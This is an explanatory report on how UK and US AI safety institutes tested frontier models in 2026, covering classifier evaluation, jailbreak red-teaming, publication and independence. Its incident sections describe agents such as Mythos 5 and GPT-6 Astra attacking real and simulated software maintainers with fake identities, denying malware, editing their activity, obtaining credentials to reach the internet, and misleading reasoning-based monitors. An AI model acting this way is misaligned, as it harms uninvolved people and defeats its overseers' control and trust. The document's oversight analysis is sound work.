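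NNSA had to keep its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they then tested the classifier on artificial prompts. Anthropic generated more than 300 of these, based partly on examples from NNSA, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Officials checked whether the classifier had labelled the prompts correctly, and Anthropic used their comments to improve it.

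In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. About 73% of the prompts must therefore have been harmful, because missing 5.2% of them produced an overall error rate of 3.8%. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier with a true false-alarm rate as high as about 4% could still have flagged none of them.

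When real threats are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false warnings than correct ones. Suppose people have 100,000 conversations about nuclear subjects, of which ten are dangerous. A classifier that caught 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would produce nine or ten correct warnings and about 1,000 false ones, and a person or another program would have to sort through them all.

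Anthropic saw a version of this problem when it tried the classifier on a share of real conversations. News from the Middle East led more people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier wrongly flagged some of their conversations. A second tool, which reviews groups of flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red team, who did not know it was running. This is encouraging, but the red team's prompts were deliberately worrying, and a real attacker would be more likely to disguise a request.

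NNSA contributed its judgement about what the classifier should look for, without having to write the classifier, run Anthropic's service or reveal the secrets behind that judgement. Anthropic offered to share the approach with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's body for frontier developers. The same division of work might suit other subjects where governments hold secret knowledge about weapons or attackers.

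### Whether helping the developer compromises the judge

An institute that tells a developer how to improve its safeguards and then assesses them has a conflict of interest, much like an auditor who audits accounts they helped to prepare. After months of regular meetings, testers may come to share the developer's view of which weaknesses matter and may want the joint project to look successful. When OpenAI offered the American institute early access in 2024, Schwartz warned in *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government improve AI* that the company's efforts to shape the rules in its favour could undermine the institute's purpose.

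Working together can also make a retest misleading, even if everyone is honest. OpenAI improved its monitoring by measuring it against universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found. If the same testers later find the system harder to break, the safeguards may have improved in general, or only against that team's usual methods.

But refusing to help developers would also do harm, because testers who found a serious gap and kept the details to themselves would leave the public exposed for longer. Red teams also have an incentive to be critical, because they succeed when they break something. UK AISI's results give some support to this defence, since it reported universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, including those of the companies it had helped.

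The conflict of interest affects some claims more than others. A report that testers broke a system in six hours is hard to turn into an endorsement, but when testers call the safeguards "substantially strengthened", they are judging a project they took part in. OpenAI attributed that view to UK AISI in its own post, where it also served as praise for OpenAI's product. The judgement would be more convincing if testers who had not worked on the safeguards agreed.

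An institute could reduce the conflict by giving the final test to people who took no part in the repairs. They might come from another team, the other country's institute or a private evaluator. The original testers could explain known weaknesses so that the new team did not spend time rediscovering them. An institute could also keep some of its test requests secret from the developer to make it harder to fit the safeguards to the test. It should not withhold a working attack for this purpose, because that would leave a known gap open.

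A separate team is expensive, and few people have the necessary skills. A small institute may have to use the same experts for both jobs, and should at least disclose this if it does. It can also report how long the attack took, what inside access the testers had and whether they checked the final version. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reported how long the attack took and stated that UK AISI had not verified the final safeguards.

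## Running dangerous tests without causing harm

A model can do harm during a test as well as after its release. To find the limits of its abilities, testers switch off the filters that block cyber attacks, then give the model software tools, a difficult goal and many hours to work. If the model is good at hacking and can reach a real computer, the test could do the same damage as an attack, even though the testers intend no harm.

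### The usual protections

The most important protection is an isolated network. An agent with no connection to the internet can attack only the machines its testers have provided. But isolation makes some tests less realistic, because human attackers look things up and download tools. Testers can recover some of the realism by supplying tools in advance, allowing connections to a short list of sites, or building imitation websites.

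Testers also limit the passwords, keys and other credentials the agent can use. An agent doesn't need the institute's own keys to attack a simulated company, and a key left within its reach can let it out of the isolated test environment. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 obtained credentials that gave it internet access in one of Anthropic's tests.

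In live monitoring, a person, a program or a second model watches the agent while it works, because a later review can't prevent an attack, only explain it. Monitoring works best when testers agree on stop rules in advance, such as ending the run if the agent tries to contact an unapproved address. Without such a rule, staff have to decide on the spot whether odd behaviour is a problem, and they may be tempted to let an expensive run finish.

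Testers can also tell the agent what is off limits, but this protects nobody if the agent ignores it.

### What happened in July 2026

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of a new cyber range with an existing one. Staff ran seven models a total of 122 times with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems, but staff had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would.

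In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the test and took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 misbehaved in about 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%. These figures are a poor guide to how often either model would misbehave elsewhere, partly because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. Ending one run may leave others to continue its work, so a stop rule has to cover every run in a test.

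Most of the actions came from a single Mythos 5 agent. It found a real project on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and apparently mistook it for part of the test. It then attempted a supply-chain attack, which means hiding malicious code in software that other people will use. The maintainers who look after the project's code had to approve any change, so the agent researched them, created several fake identities and used these to press a real maintainer to accept the code. It also sent people messages and files, some of them malicious.

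When someone warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it and used a second fake account to support the denial. It also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces a 34.5-hour timeline of these events from the institute's technical report.

The maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment, which the agent could briefly access. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that some attempts came close to succeeding and that people's caution, rather than a reliable technical barrier, had stopped them.

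On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring detected data leaving through a network used to disguise the origin of internet traffic. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines. The response was fast, but the unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July, and nobody had been watching the test live. The institute published its account on 4 August.

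UK AISI had already done a fair amount of work on containing agents. In March 2026 it released SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether agents can break out of a sandbox, and in early July it described using frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in its own research platform. But the agents in this incident used the internet connection that staff had given them, rather than breaking out of a sandbox.

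Mistakes in the test were partly to blame. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were correct. Staff had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

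### Why Mythos 5 carried on

Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* describes how the agent first ruled out one method because it would hurt people in the real world. The agent then wavered over whether it was in a simulation, eventually concluded that the consequences were real, and continued the attack.

On 23 October, UK AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of this behaviour. The institute gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far and either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. Staff then edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026), the edit did not reduce the rate of attacks. The model would agree that an attack was harmful and then carry it out.

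Mythos 5 often justified its actions by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated. The institute never saw it make the opposite mistake of taking a simulated target for a real one, which should sometimes have happened if the model were simply confused. The institute calls this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model's reasoning favoured conclusions that let it continue with the task.

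Anthropic restarted the test from a particular point in the record. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The gap is good evidence that something about Mythos 5, and not only the institute's poor setup, contributed to the attack. However, the replays started late enough that the attack was a likely next step, so the 83% rate is weak evidence of how often the model would get that far in a new task.

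Neither analysis fully explains the cause. UK AISI studied only cyber tests, and a model's written reasoning does not necessarily show why it acted as it did. The institute says identifying the cause would take more experiments and more information about how Anthropic trained the model.

The findings also affect how testers monitor agents, because a monitor that reads an agent's explanations can be misled by them. Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, but acknowledged that one of its AI monitors probably would not have, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. A simple rule that blocks unapproved addresses avoids this problem because it applies regardless of the agent's reasoning.

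### What the institute changed

In August, UK AISI promised finer control over which internet addresses its cyber ranges could reach, and monitoring that could block an agent's actions during a test. It said it already had such network controls in all its other evaluations. Staff would have to justify internet access each time and check that each challenge could be solved by the intended route. The institute also searched its old records for similar behaviour. It had scanned about 40,000 of them, containing nearly four million messages, when iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

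On 1 October, the institute published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. Staff kept the internet off for all the tests on the hardened cyber range that were reported in December, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra still completed all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that were not cut short. Isolation may lower a model's score on some tests, but here it did not stop the institute from finding a serious ability.

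The router fault in that range was another configuration mistake, only months after the first ones. Because internet access was off, the fault affected only the accuracy of the test. This is a good reason to use several layers of protection, since even careful staff will sometimes misconfigure one. The institute plans to strengthen network isolation in the next version of the range.

### Turning the incident into a test

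UK AISI could not repeat the July attack on real people to see whether other models would do the same. Instead, it used what it had learned to build a simulation with imitation developers and websites. There it tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, with the cyber classifiers off. The results appear in Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026):

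| Model | Runs with a complete supply-chain attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Nobody had asked for these attacks. Astra created fake identities to deceive the simulated developers and posted comments from fake accounts disputing accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

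Unclear instructions could have been part of the problem, so staff rewrote them to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets. This makes misunderstanding a less convincing explanation, but suggests that clear instructions may help.

The percentages would fit 48 runs of each model, with Astra completing 14 attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol completing 3, although other totals are possible. Those counts would give 95% Wilson intervals of about 18–43% for Astra and 2–17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference between the models would be unlikely to be due to chance, but the exact rates would still be uncertain.

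The institute designed the situation around a known failure and removed a safeguard that ordinary customers have, so the 29.2% figure doesn't show how often Astra would attack someone in its ordinary work. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in a broader simulation, reviewers flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times in 54,218 tasks, or about once in 1,600. GPT-5.6 Sol had 73 such flags. OpenAI also says its own tests show that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

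These results can all be correct. A model may break rules less often in general and still be more likely to launch a supply-chain attack when a hard hacking task seems to call for one. A customer who uses Astra for routine office work should probably care more about the broad result, while someone planning to run it on difficult cyber tasks should pay more attention to UK AISI's.

The institute considers simulation awareness the main limitation. As in other alignment tests, a model that recognises the simulation may behave better than it otherwise would. Here it might also attack more freely because it thinks nobody will get hurt. That explanation for an attack would not be very reassuring, since Mythos 5 convinced itself that real targets were simulated.

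The simulation is more useful for comparing models under the same conditions. A developer could retrain a model, run the test again and see whether the rate falls, without endangering anyone. However, the test checks for a known kind of failure. UK AISI calls spotting new kinds an urgent and open technical question, and in July it found one by accident.

### Whether the government was more careful

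AI developers and their contractors had similar accidents in 2026. Kumari describes the main ones:

| Tester | How agents reached the internet | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Staff allowed it | Tried to get malicious code into a real project |
| OpenAI | Agents got past controls meant to block it | Accessed some internal data and service credentials at Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, through a contractor | A configuration mistake | Gained access to the systems of three organisations |
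| Meta, through a contractor | A testing error | Exploited a flaw in a real website and altered its database |

Obsolete identifies Anthropic's contractor as Irregular, which had worked with UK AISI on computing budgets. It also says OpenAI disclosed a similar mistake by the same firm.

UK AISI's agents seem to have done less damage than the others, but that is weak evidence that the institute was more careful, since a maintainer's refusal stopped the worst attack. It was less careful about internet access. The others meant to keep their agents off the internet and failed, whereas Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that UK AISI gave Mythos 5 access deliberately. Claude had also been misled in Anthropic's own tests, where Anthropic told it that it was in a simulation without internet access.

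UK AISI also had recent warnings. On 21 July, four days before its agents began their unsanctioned activity, it published its own findings on cheating, which included models attacking machines outside the task. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack the same day. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that models with internet access and no cyber classifiers had attacked real targets. The institute says that open internet access had been an acceptable risk with earlier models, and that it did not revisit the decision to allow it quickly enough as models improved.

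UK AISI handled the aftermath better than OpenAI did. Its own monitoring caught the problem, whereas Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems before OpenAI confirmed responsibility. UK AISI published a 35-page technical report within a week, which Obsolete compares favourably with OpenAI's first account. However, this comparison can include only incidents that testers find and disclose, and nobody has published how many risky tests each organisation ran. The evidence suggests that the institute was more open than OpenAI, but it doesn't show that government testing is inherently safer.

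### What a public body owes the people affected

Red-teaming requires the owner's consent, and the maintainers had not given it. The news site The Record reported that they had no connection to the evaluation. Because a government body's test had exposed them to an attack, that body owed them a prompt warning and help checking what the agents had done, whether or not the attack succeeded.

UK AISI seems to have met much of this obligation. Before it published its report, it told GitHub what had happened, worked with the company to remove what the agents had left behind, and notified users the model had contacted. It also contacted other affected parties. It did not publicly identify the project, which may have spared the maintainers unwanted attention. Even a failed attack can take volunteers hours to check, and a public body could reasonably offer to pay for that time without requiring proof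 of serious damage.

The people affected also deserve an account from someone outside the institute. UK AISI said in August that it intended to have METR carry out an independent review and was still working out the scope. Anthropic's agreement with METR over Anthropic's own incidents is a useful model. It lets METR read records from outside the period in question and speak to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. METR has the technical skill to review UK AISI, but its testing platform depends on the institute's software. A reviewer with fewer working ties to the institute might be better placed to judge whether the test should have gone ahead.

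In October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries called for industry-wide containment standards, independent oversight and a registry of serious incidents. They also wanted developers to keep new frontier models off external networks at first. A registry would help testers avoid repeating each other's mistakes, provided that governments also had to report their own incidents. MPs who want to give evaluators a legal right to test models could pair that right with a duty to report incidents.

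## Reporting the findings and staying independent

Neither UK AISI nor its American counterpart can block the release of a model. After testing one, an institute can only report what it found. Its influence therefore depends on who hears the findings, whether they hear in time to act, and whether a company or a politician can stop the institute from reporting them.

### Who learns what, and when

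| Audience | What it usually gets | When | What the institute may hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Working attacks and the details needed to reproduce them | During the tests, if possible before release | Secret intelligence, some test questions |
| Government | What the results mean for national security, including results too sensitive to publish | Often before publication | Some of the developer's trade secrets |
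| Public | Scores, methods and a summary of weaknesses | At release, or days to months later | Jailbreak methods, dangerous biology, details of unreleased products |

Suppose tests show that a model can break into the networks of small companies. The developer needs the full records of the attacks to train its filters to recognise them. A national cyber agency needs to know which defences failed so it can advise companies. The owner of a small company only needs a plain warning and a list of things to fix.

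Much of the reporting to government happens in meetings. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) describes exercises and briefings in which UK AISI helped national security officials and other departments plan for new AI abilities and practise working together in a crisis. The institute's findings also reach allied governments, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

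The public learns of an institute's findings from the institute itself or from the developer's system card, where the developer chooses which findings to include and how to word them. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. UK AISI may have found more. But CAISI may have reported weaknesses that it or the companies preferred to keep private, so the absence of its findings from the cards is fairly weak evidence about the quality of its work.

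Institutes have good security reasons to keep some findings from the public, at least for a while. In software, someone who finds a flaw usually tells the maker first and the public after the repair. In September 2025 the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency, examined how far this practice could work for AI safeguards. The practice suits a specific fault, such as a filter left switched off by mistake. Jailbreaks are harder to handle this way, because variations may still work after the repair and nobody can say exactly when publication becomes safe. An institute can still disclose that a gap existed, how serious it was and how long the repair took.

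Commercial secrecy should normally end sooner. A developer can reasonably object if an institute reveals an unannounced product, but not once the product is released. The design of the safeguards may need to stay secret for longer because both attackers and competitors could use it. Embarrassment is a poor reason to withhold a result, but outsiders can't tell whether a result was withheld for that reason or a good one unless the institute says so.

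### Whether findings change a release

Developers often repair what the institutes find. There is much less evidence that they postpone or cancel a release because of it.

| Model | Institute's finding | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Two security flaws (CAISI) | OpenAI repaired them within one business day | Fix made, after release |
| GPT-5, 2025 | More than a dozen vulnerabilities (UK AISI) | OpenAI changed the product and its filters | Fix made |
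| GPT-5.5, 2026 | A universal jailbreak (UK AISI) | OpenAI updated the safeguards, but UK AISI could not check the final version | Fix made, not confirmed by the institute |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Universal cyber jailbreaks (UK AISI) | OpenAI limited access after talks with the US administration | Release delayed, no public link to the finding |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5, 2026 | Unpublished (CAISI) | The Commerce Department imposed export controls | Access suspended by another body |
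| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | Cyber scores close to those of older models (both institutes) | Anthropic released it | Noted |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Supply-chain attacks that nobody requested, in simulation (UK AISI) | OpenAI released it | Noted |

The fixes are the best evidence that the institutes matter. Beaumont counts dozens of vulnerabilities from UK AISI's biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 alone. Attackers might have found some of them later, when the models had many more users. The fixes let the companies release models with fewer weaknesses, but they don't show that either company would have held a model back if a fix had failed.

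The two clearest interruptions of 2026 came from elsewhere in the US government. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which forced Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals, even inside the United States. CAISI is part of the same department and seems to have tested the model a few days earlier, and its director was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle between presidential advisers, business leaders and cabinet members. UK AISI was testing Mythos 5 by late July, so the controls did not last in full.

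Four members of Congress, two from each party, could not tell what part the tests had played either. They asked the department which technical evaluations and standards of evidence it had used, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, from Sam Liccardo's office. They worried that the decision could set a precedent for other developers. The decision shows that a government can stop a model without giving its AI safety institute the power to do so, if another law allows it.

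Transformer reports that the administration delayed the release of GPT-5.6 and then approved it. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* describes a letter from five senators who called the government's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and warned that it could push customers towards Chinese models. UK AISI was finding jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 up to its launch, but neither account connects the jailbreaks to the delay.

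Testing has not necessarily failed when a developer only notes the result. The 2024 cyber scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave Anthropic little reason to delay the release. GPT-6 Astra is a harder case, because the model deceived simulated developers and attacked them without being asked. OpenAI could reply that testers had switched off filters that the public version has. The model was already on the market when UK AISI published the result on 28 September, so the main readers who could still act on it were customers deciding how much freedom to give an Astra agent.

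These public cases probably understate the institutes' effect on launch timing. A developer that delays a launch by three days to fix a flaw doesn't need to announce the delay, and an institute that wants to be invited back has little reason to publicize it.

### Influence beyond a single release

Repairing one model's filters protects the users of that model. An institute can have a wider effect by changing how developers work, because better methods carry over to models it never tests.

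UK AISI made this aim explicit on 12 October 2026 with *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. The paper gives the institute's view of the new challenges frontier developers face and the technical practices they most urgently need, and explains how the institute will work with industry and others to develop those practices. The government had tried something similar before the Bletchley Park summit, when it published a guide to safety practices, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), and encouraged companies to publish their own safety policies. Its technical team was then only a few months old. UK AISI can now draw on three years of testing, including its own accident in July.

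Some of its recent testing already has this wider scope. In July 2026 it described early lessons from red-teaming the internal monitors that frontier AI companies use to watch for misbehaviour by their own models. A company may use the same monitor on several generations of models, so a weakness in it matters for longer than a weakness in one release.

No developer has to follow the October paper, and in early December it was too soon to tell whether any would change its practices in response. Practices drawn up with industry may also be close to what the companies already do. However, voluntary guidance can later become the basis for binding rules. If Parliament creates the AI regulator that a committee of MPs wants, the regulator will need a definition of good practice, and UK AISI will have one ready. Developers could report in their system cards which of the practices they follow, which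 will give an earlier sign of the paper's influence.

### The British and American publication records

UK AISI published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview about a week after Anthropic announced the model, while governments and companies were still working out what it meant for their defences. The institute's first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, covered two years of tests. It found that models could complete, more than 40% of the time, software tasks that take a person an hour, up from less than 5% in late 2023. The report helps ministers see where AI is heading, but it is less useful to customers choosing between products because some of its comparisons don't name the models.

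The UK's reporting record is good but far from complete. UK AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, but the titles and summaries of its posts up to then name only five as models it tested. Readers cannot tell whether the unnamed models did better or worse than those five.

Before the halt, CAISI published several assessments of Chinese open-weight models. It judged Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, to be the most capable model from a Chinese developer at the time, though behind the leading American ones. NIST also lists an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro from April 2026.

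In the first half of June 2026, the White House reportedly told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while agencies carried out Trump's executive order of 2 June. A Wall Street Journal article, which the Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, attributed the instruction to officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The article appeared the week after the executive order and cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. The White House's quoted reply praised Cairncross and did not address the halt.

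The stated reason was that agencies needed time to set up the new testing process. Some officials suspected that Cairncross and his allies also wanted more control over model evaluation, and complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Both explanations could be true, but the administration said it had finished the testing framework by its August deadline and the halt continued for months afterwards, so setup time can't be the whole explanation. CAISI kept testing models and advising other agencies throughout the halt.

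One assessment did appear during the halt. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint results on Kimi K3 on 23 July and updated the page on 12 August. The administration may have allowed it because the model was Chinese and trailed its American rivals, or because the British could have published their part anyway. If the first explanation is right, the exception is somewhat worrying, because a centre that publishes only when the results favour its own country's companies misleads readers even if every figure is accurate.

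The centre had not properly resumed publishing its research by 8 November, when the Associated Press reported that it had stopped. That autumn it still released draft guidance on testing methods, and Scale AI published the DualChem results from its partnership with the centre. Outsiders could therefore learn how the American government thought models should be tested, but very little about how particular models had performed in its tests.

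#### What Congress asked

Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August. He asked why the White House had removed CAISI's directors, why CAISI had taken down information about its agreements with companies, and what justified blocking its assessments. He also asked how the department would measure the risks of Chinese open-weight models while CAISI had no permanent director.

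Much of the letter concerns propaganda. The administration's own AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna complained that CAISI's latest evaluations left this out and asked whether future ones would include it. The plan's wording gave him little to enforce, because officials could always decide that publication was not appropriate.

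Khanna's letter relies on press reports for its account of the halt, so it does not independently confirm them. He asked for answers by 1 September, but the department has a poor record with such requests. In October, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, told Lutnick that his department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years, according to the committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). Her complaint was about the whole department, not CAISI specifically.

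### The American centre's year

The centre had three heads in 2026. In April the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over. Some officials told the Journal they thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic.

Chris Fall took his place the same month and stayed until July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 20 July that the Commerce Department had confirmed his resignation. A department official said Fall's appointment had always been temporary, but Khanna cites reports that the White House pushed him out too. The department gave CyberScoop no further details, so the public evidence does not show which account is right.

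Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but had not by 8 November. An acting director who also runs a large agency has less time for the centre and may find it hard to resist pressure from the White House. Developers also have to decide how much to tell an institute without knowing who will soon be in charge of their confidential information.

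The centre lost standing in other ways. In May, on instructions from the White House, it took down the announcement of its new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. A national security memo published in early June discussed AI threats and named security officials but left CAISI out. Still, the centre seems to have lost influence faster than ability. It kept some capable staff, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, and OpenAI was urging the government to give it more responsibility.

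### The White House connection

In November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre, by then called CAISSI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). La Nación's fuller text, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, attributes this to two former government officials who knew about the discussions and stayed anonymous to protect current staff from reprisals. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

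The accounts of two former officials with knowledge of the discussions are reasonable evidence that someone made the request. The officials did not claim that anyone had changed a finding. The report also does not specify which White House office was involved or how often staff would report to it.

Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry, and that politics could affect decisions about cyber security and biological weapons. In *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, carried by HeadTopics, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argued that the administration increasingly treats model safety as a national security matter. He said this favours secrecy and pushes consumer protection, privacy and civil rights aside.

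Others think a closer connection to the president could bring the centre more attention, and perhaps more money. Even independent testing does little good if the findings never reach the people in charge. In June, CAISI apparently had relevant test results on Mythos 5 and still had little say, which gives this argument some support.

The reporting is worrying because it is informal. A formal duty to brief the White House would give the centre much the same attention and leave a record of what it said. If staff pass on results in unrecorded conversations, an official can ask them to soften a conclusion before anyone writes it down. Congress could not later compare the original conclusion with the published one, and the centre may not publish one at all. The arrangement would be much less worrying if the centre also published its assessments.

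### What would protect independence

A founding statute would make the centre harder to abolish or redirect. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June, would write CAISI's existing work into law. MeriTalk reported earlier that Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, was preparing a broader bill with the same aim. The narrower act also calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST or become a separate agency within the Commerce Department. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to another department, because the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth. Someone who has to promote an industry may hesitate to publish its failures, and in the department's 2025 announcement Lutnick said the centre would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation.

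A statute that only confirmed the centre's existence would not have prevented most of what happened in 2026, because the White House could still have removed Burns and stopped the reports. UK AISI has no founding statute either, and a British minister could probably stop its reports in a similar way.

A fixed term for the director would help if the law also limited the grounds for dismissal. If the director had had a five-year term and the law had required reasons for dismissal, the White House would have had to explain publicly why it was removing Burns after four days. American courts might not let Congress restrict the president's power to dismiss such an official. Congress could still require written reasons and set a deadline for naming a successor, which would have put pressure on the department to fill the vacancy.

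Rules on publication would probably do the most good, because people would notice when an institute didn't report. The law could require the institute to publish a short report within 30 days of a model's release, giving the version tested, the dates, the access it had, the subjects covered and the main results. If the institute had to withhold something, it would give the reason, such as an unrepaired flaw or classified information, and set a date to review the decision. Legislators with security clearance could see the withheld material. Even a one-line entry for each of CAISI's more than 40 evaluations would have shown Congress which models the centre had tested and which results it had withheld.

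Existing information law is a weak substitute for a duty to publish on a schedule, because it depends on someone knowing what to ask for and having the money to sue. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in November the administration declined to hand over key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement it had made with a nonprofit after a lawsuit.

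Limits on movement between institutes and developers have greater drawbacks, because so few people can do this work that a long ban would drive many of them away. Still, an official who hopes to join OpenAI next year may go easy on it, and a recruit who still holds shares in Anthropic has an obvious conflict. A better rule than a long ban would require new staff to sell their shares in developers and stay out of decisions about a former employer for a year or two. It could also bar departing staff from dealing with their old institute on a new employer's behalf for a similar period. Clear rules would protect recruits as well. If Burns had met a published standard on conflicts of interest, the White House would have found it harder to treat his last job as a reason to remove him.

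The last protection is to have more than one funder, so that no single official can punish an unwelcome finding by cutting the budget. Transformer reports that CAISI had about $15 million for 2026, a third of which came from a loan by a federal technology fund. The loan is not an independent source of money, because it comes from the same government as the rest of the budget. Developers would be worse funders, because the institute would depend on the companies it tests. Allied governments could pay jointly for shared tests, which would make it harder for any one of them to bury a result. A budget fixed for several years, like UK AISI's, gives some of the same protection and is much easier to arrange.

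## How government institutes compare with developers and private evaluators

An institute's independence is worth protecting only if its technical work is good. Outsiders can check that work against five criteria:

1. The institute finds serious faults that the developer missed.
2. Other testers adopt its methods.
3. Leading journals and conferences publish its research.
4. It tests models from several developers.
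5. It keeps pace with releases, so its results describe models that people still use.

An institute could meet all five and still not lead the field, because leading means doing better than others. That comparison is hard to make because developers publish only part of their own testing, and outsiders rarely know how much effort went into finding each fault. Journals also tend to favor surprising results over useful ones.

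UK AISI meets the first criterion, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged fixing weaknesses it found. The best evidence of its research quality is its work on persuasion and data poisoning, neither of which is a test of one company's new model.

### Persuasion

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes a chatbot persuasive. In three experiments, more than 76,000 British adults talked with one of 19 models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. The researchers gave the model one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or citing evidence. People rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in average final agreement between these people and a control group who had no persuasive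 conversation.

Many people had feared that the largest models, or models that knew a lot about each user, would have the most influence. Both factors turned out to matter less than how developers trained and instructed the model:

| Change | Gain in persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in training | 1.6 |
| Fitting the arguments to the individual | 0.4 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
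| Adding a "reward model" to open-weight models | 2.3 |

The reward model, a second model, predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's mind most. It made a small version of Meta's Llama at least as persuasive as an August 2024 version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Safeguards on the leading commercial models therefore wouldn't stop someone from building a persuasive chatbot out of a small open-weight model.

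The methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the researchers told a later version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims didn't seem to be what persuaded people, since telling another model to invent information made that model less accurate and no more persuasive.

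Science published the study in December 2025, so it meets the third criterion. UK AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* is fairly cautious about the study's practical implications. The institute had seen little evidence of anyone using such systems for malicious persuasion at scale and did not know whether people would hold long political conversations with a chatbot outside a survey.

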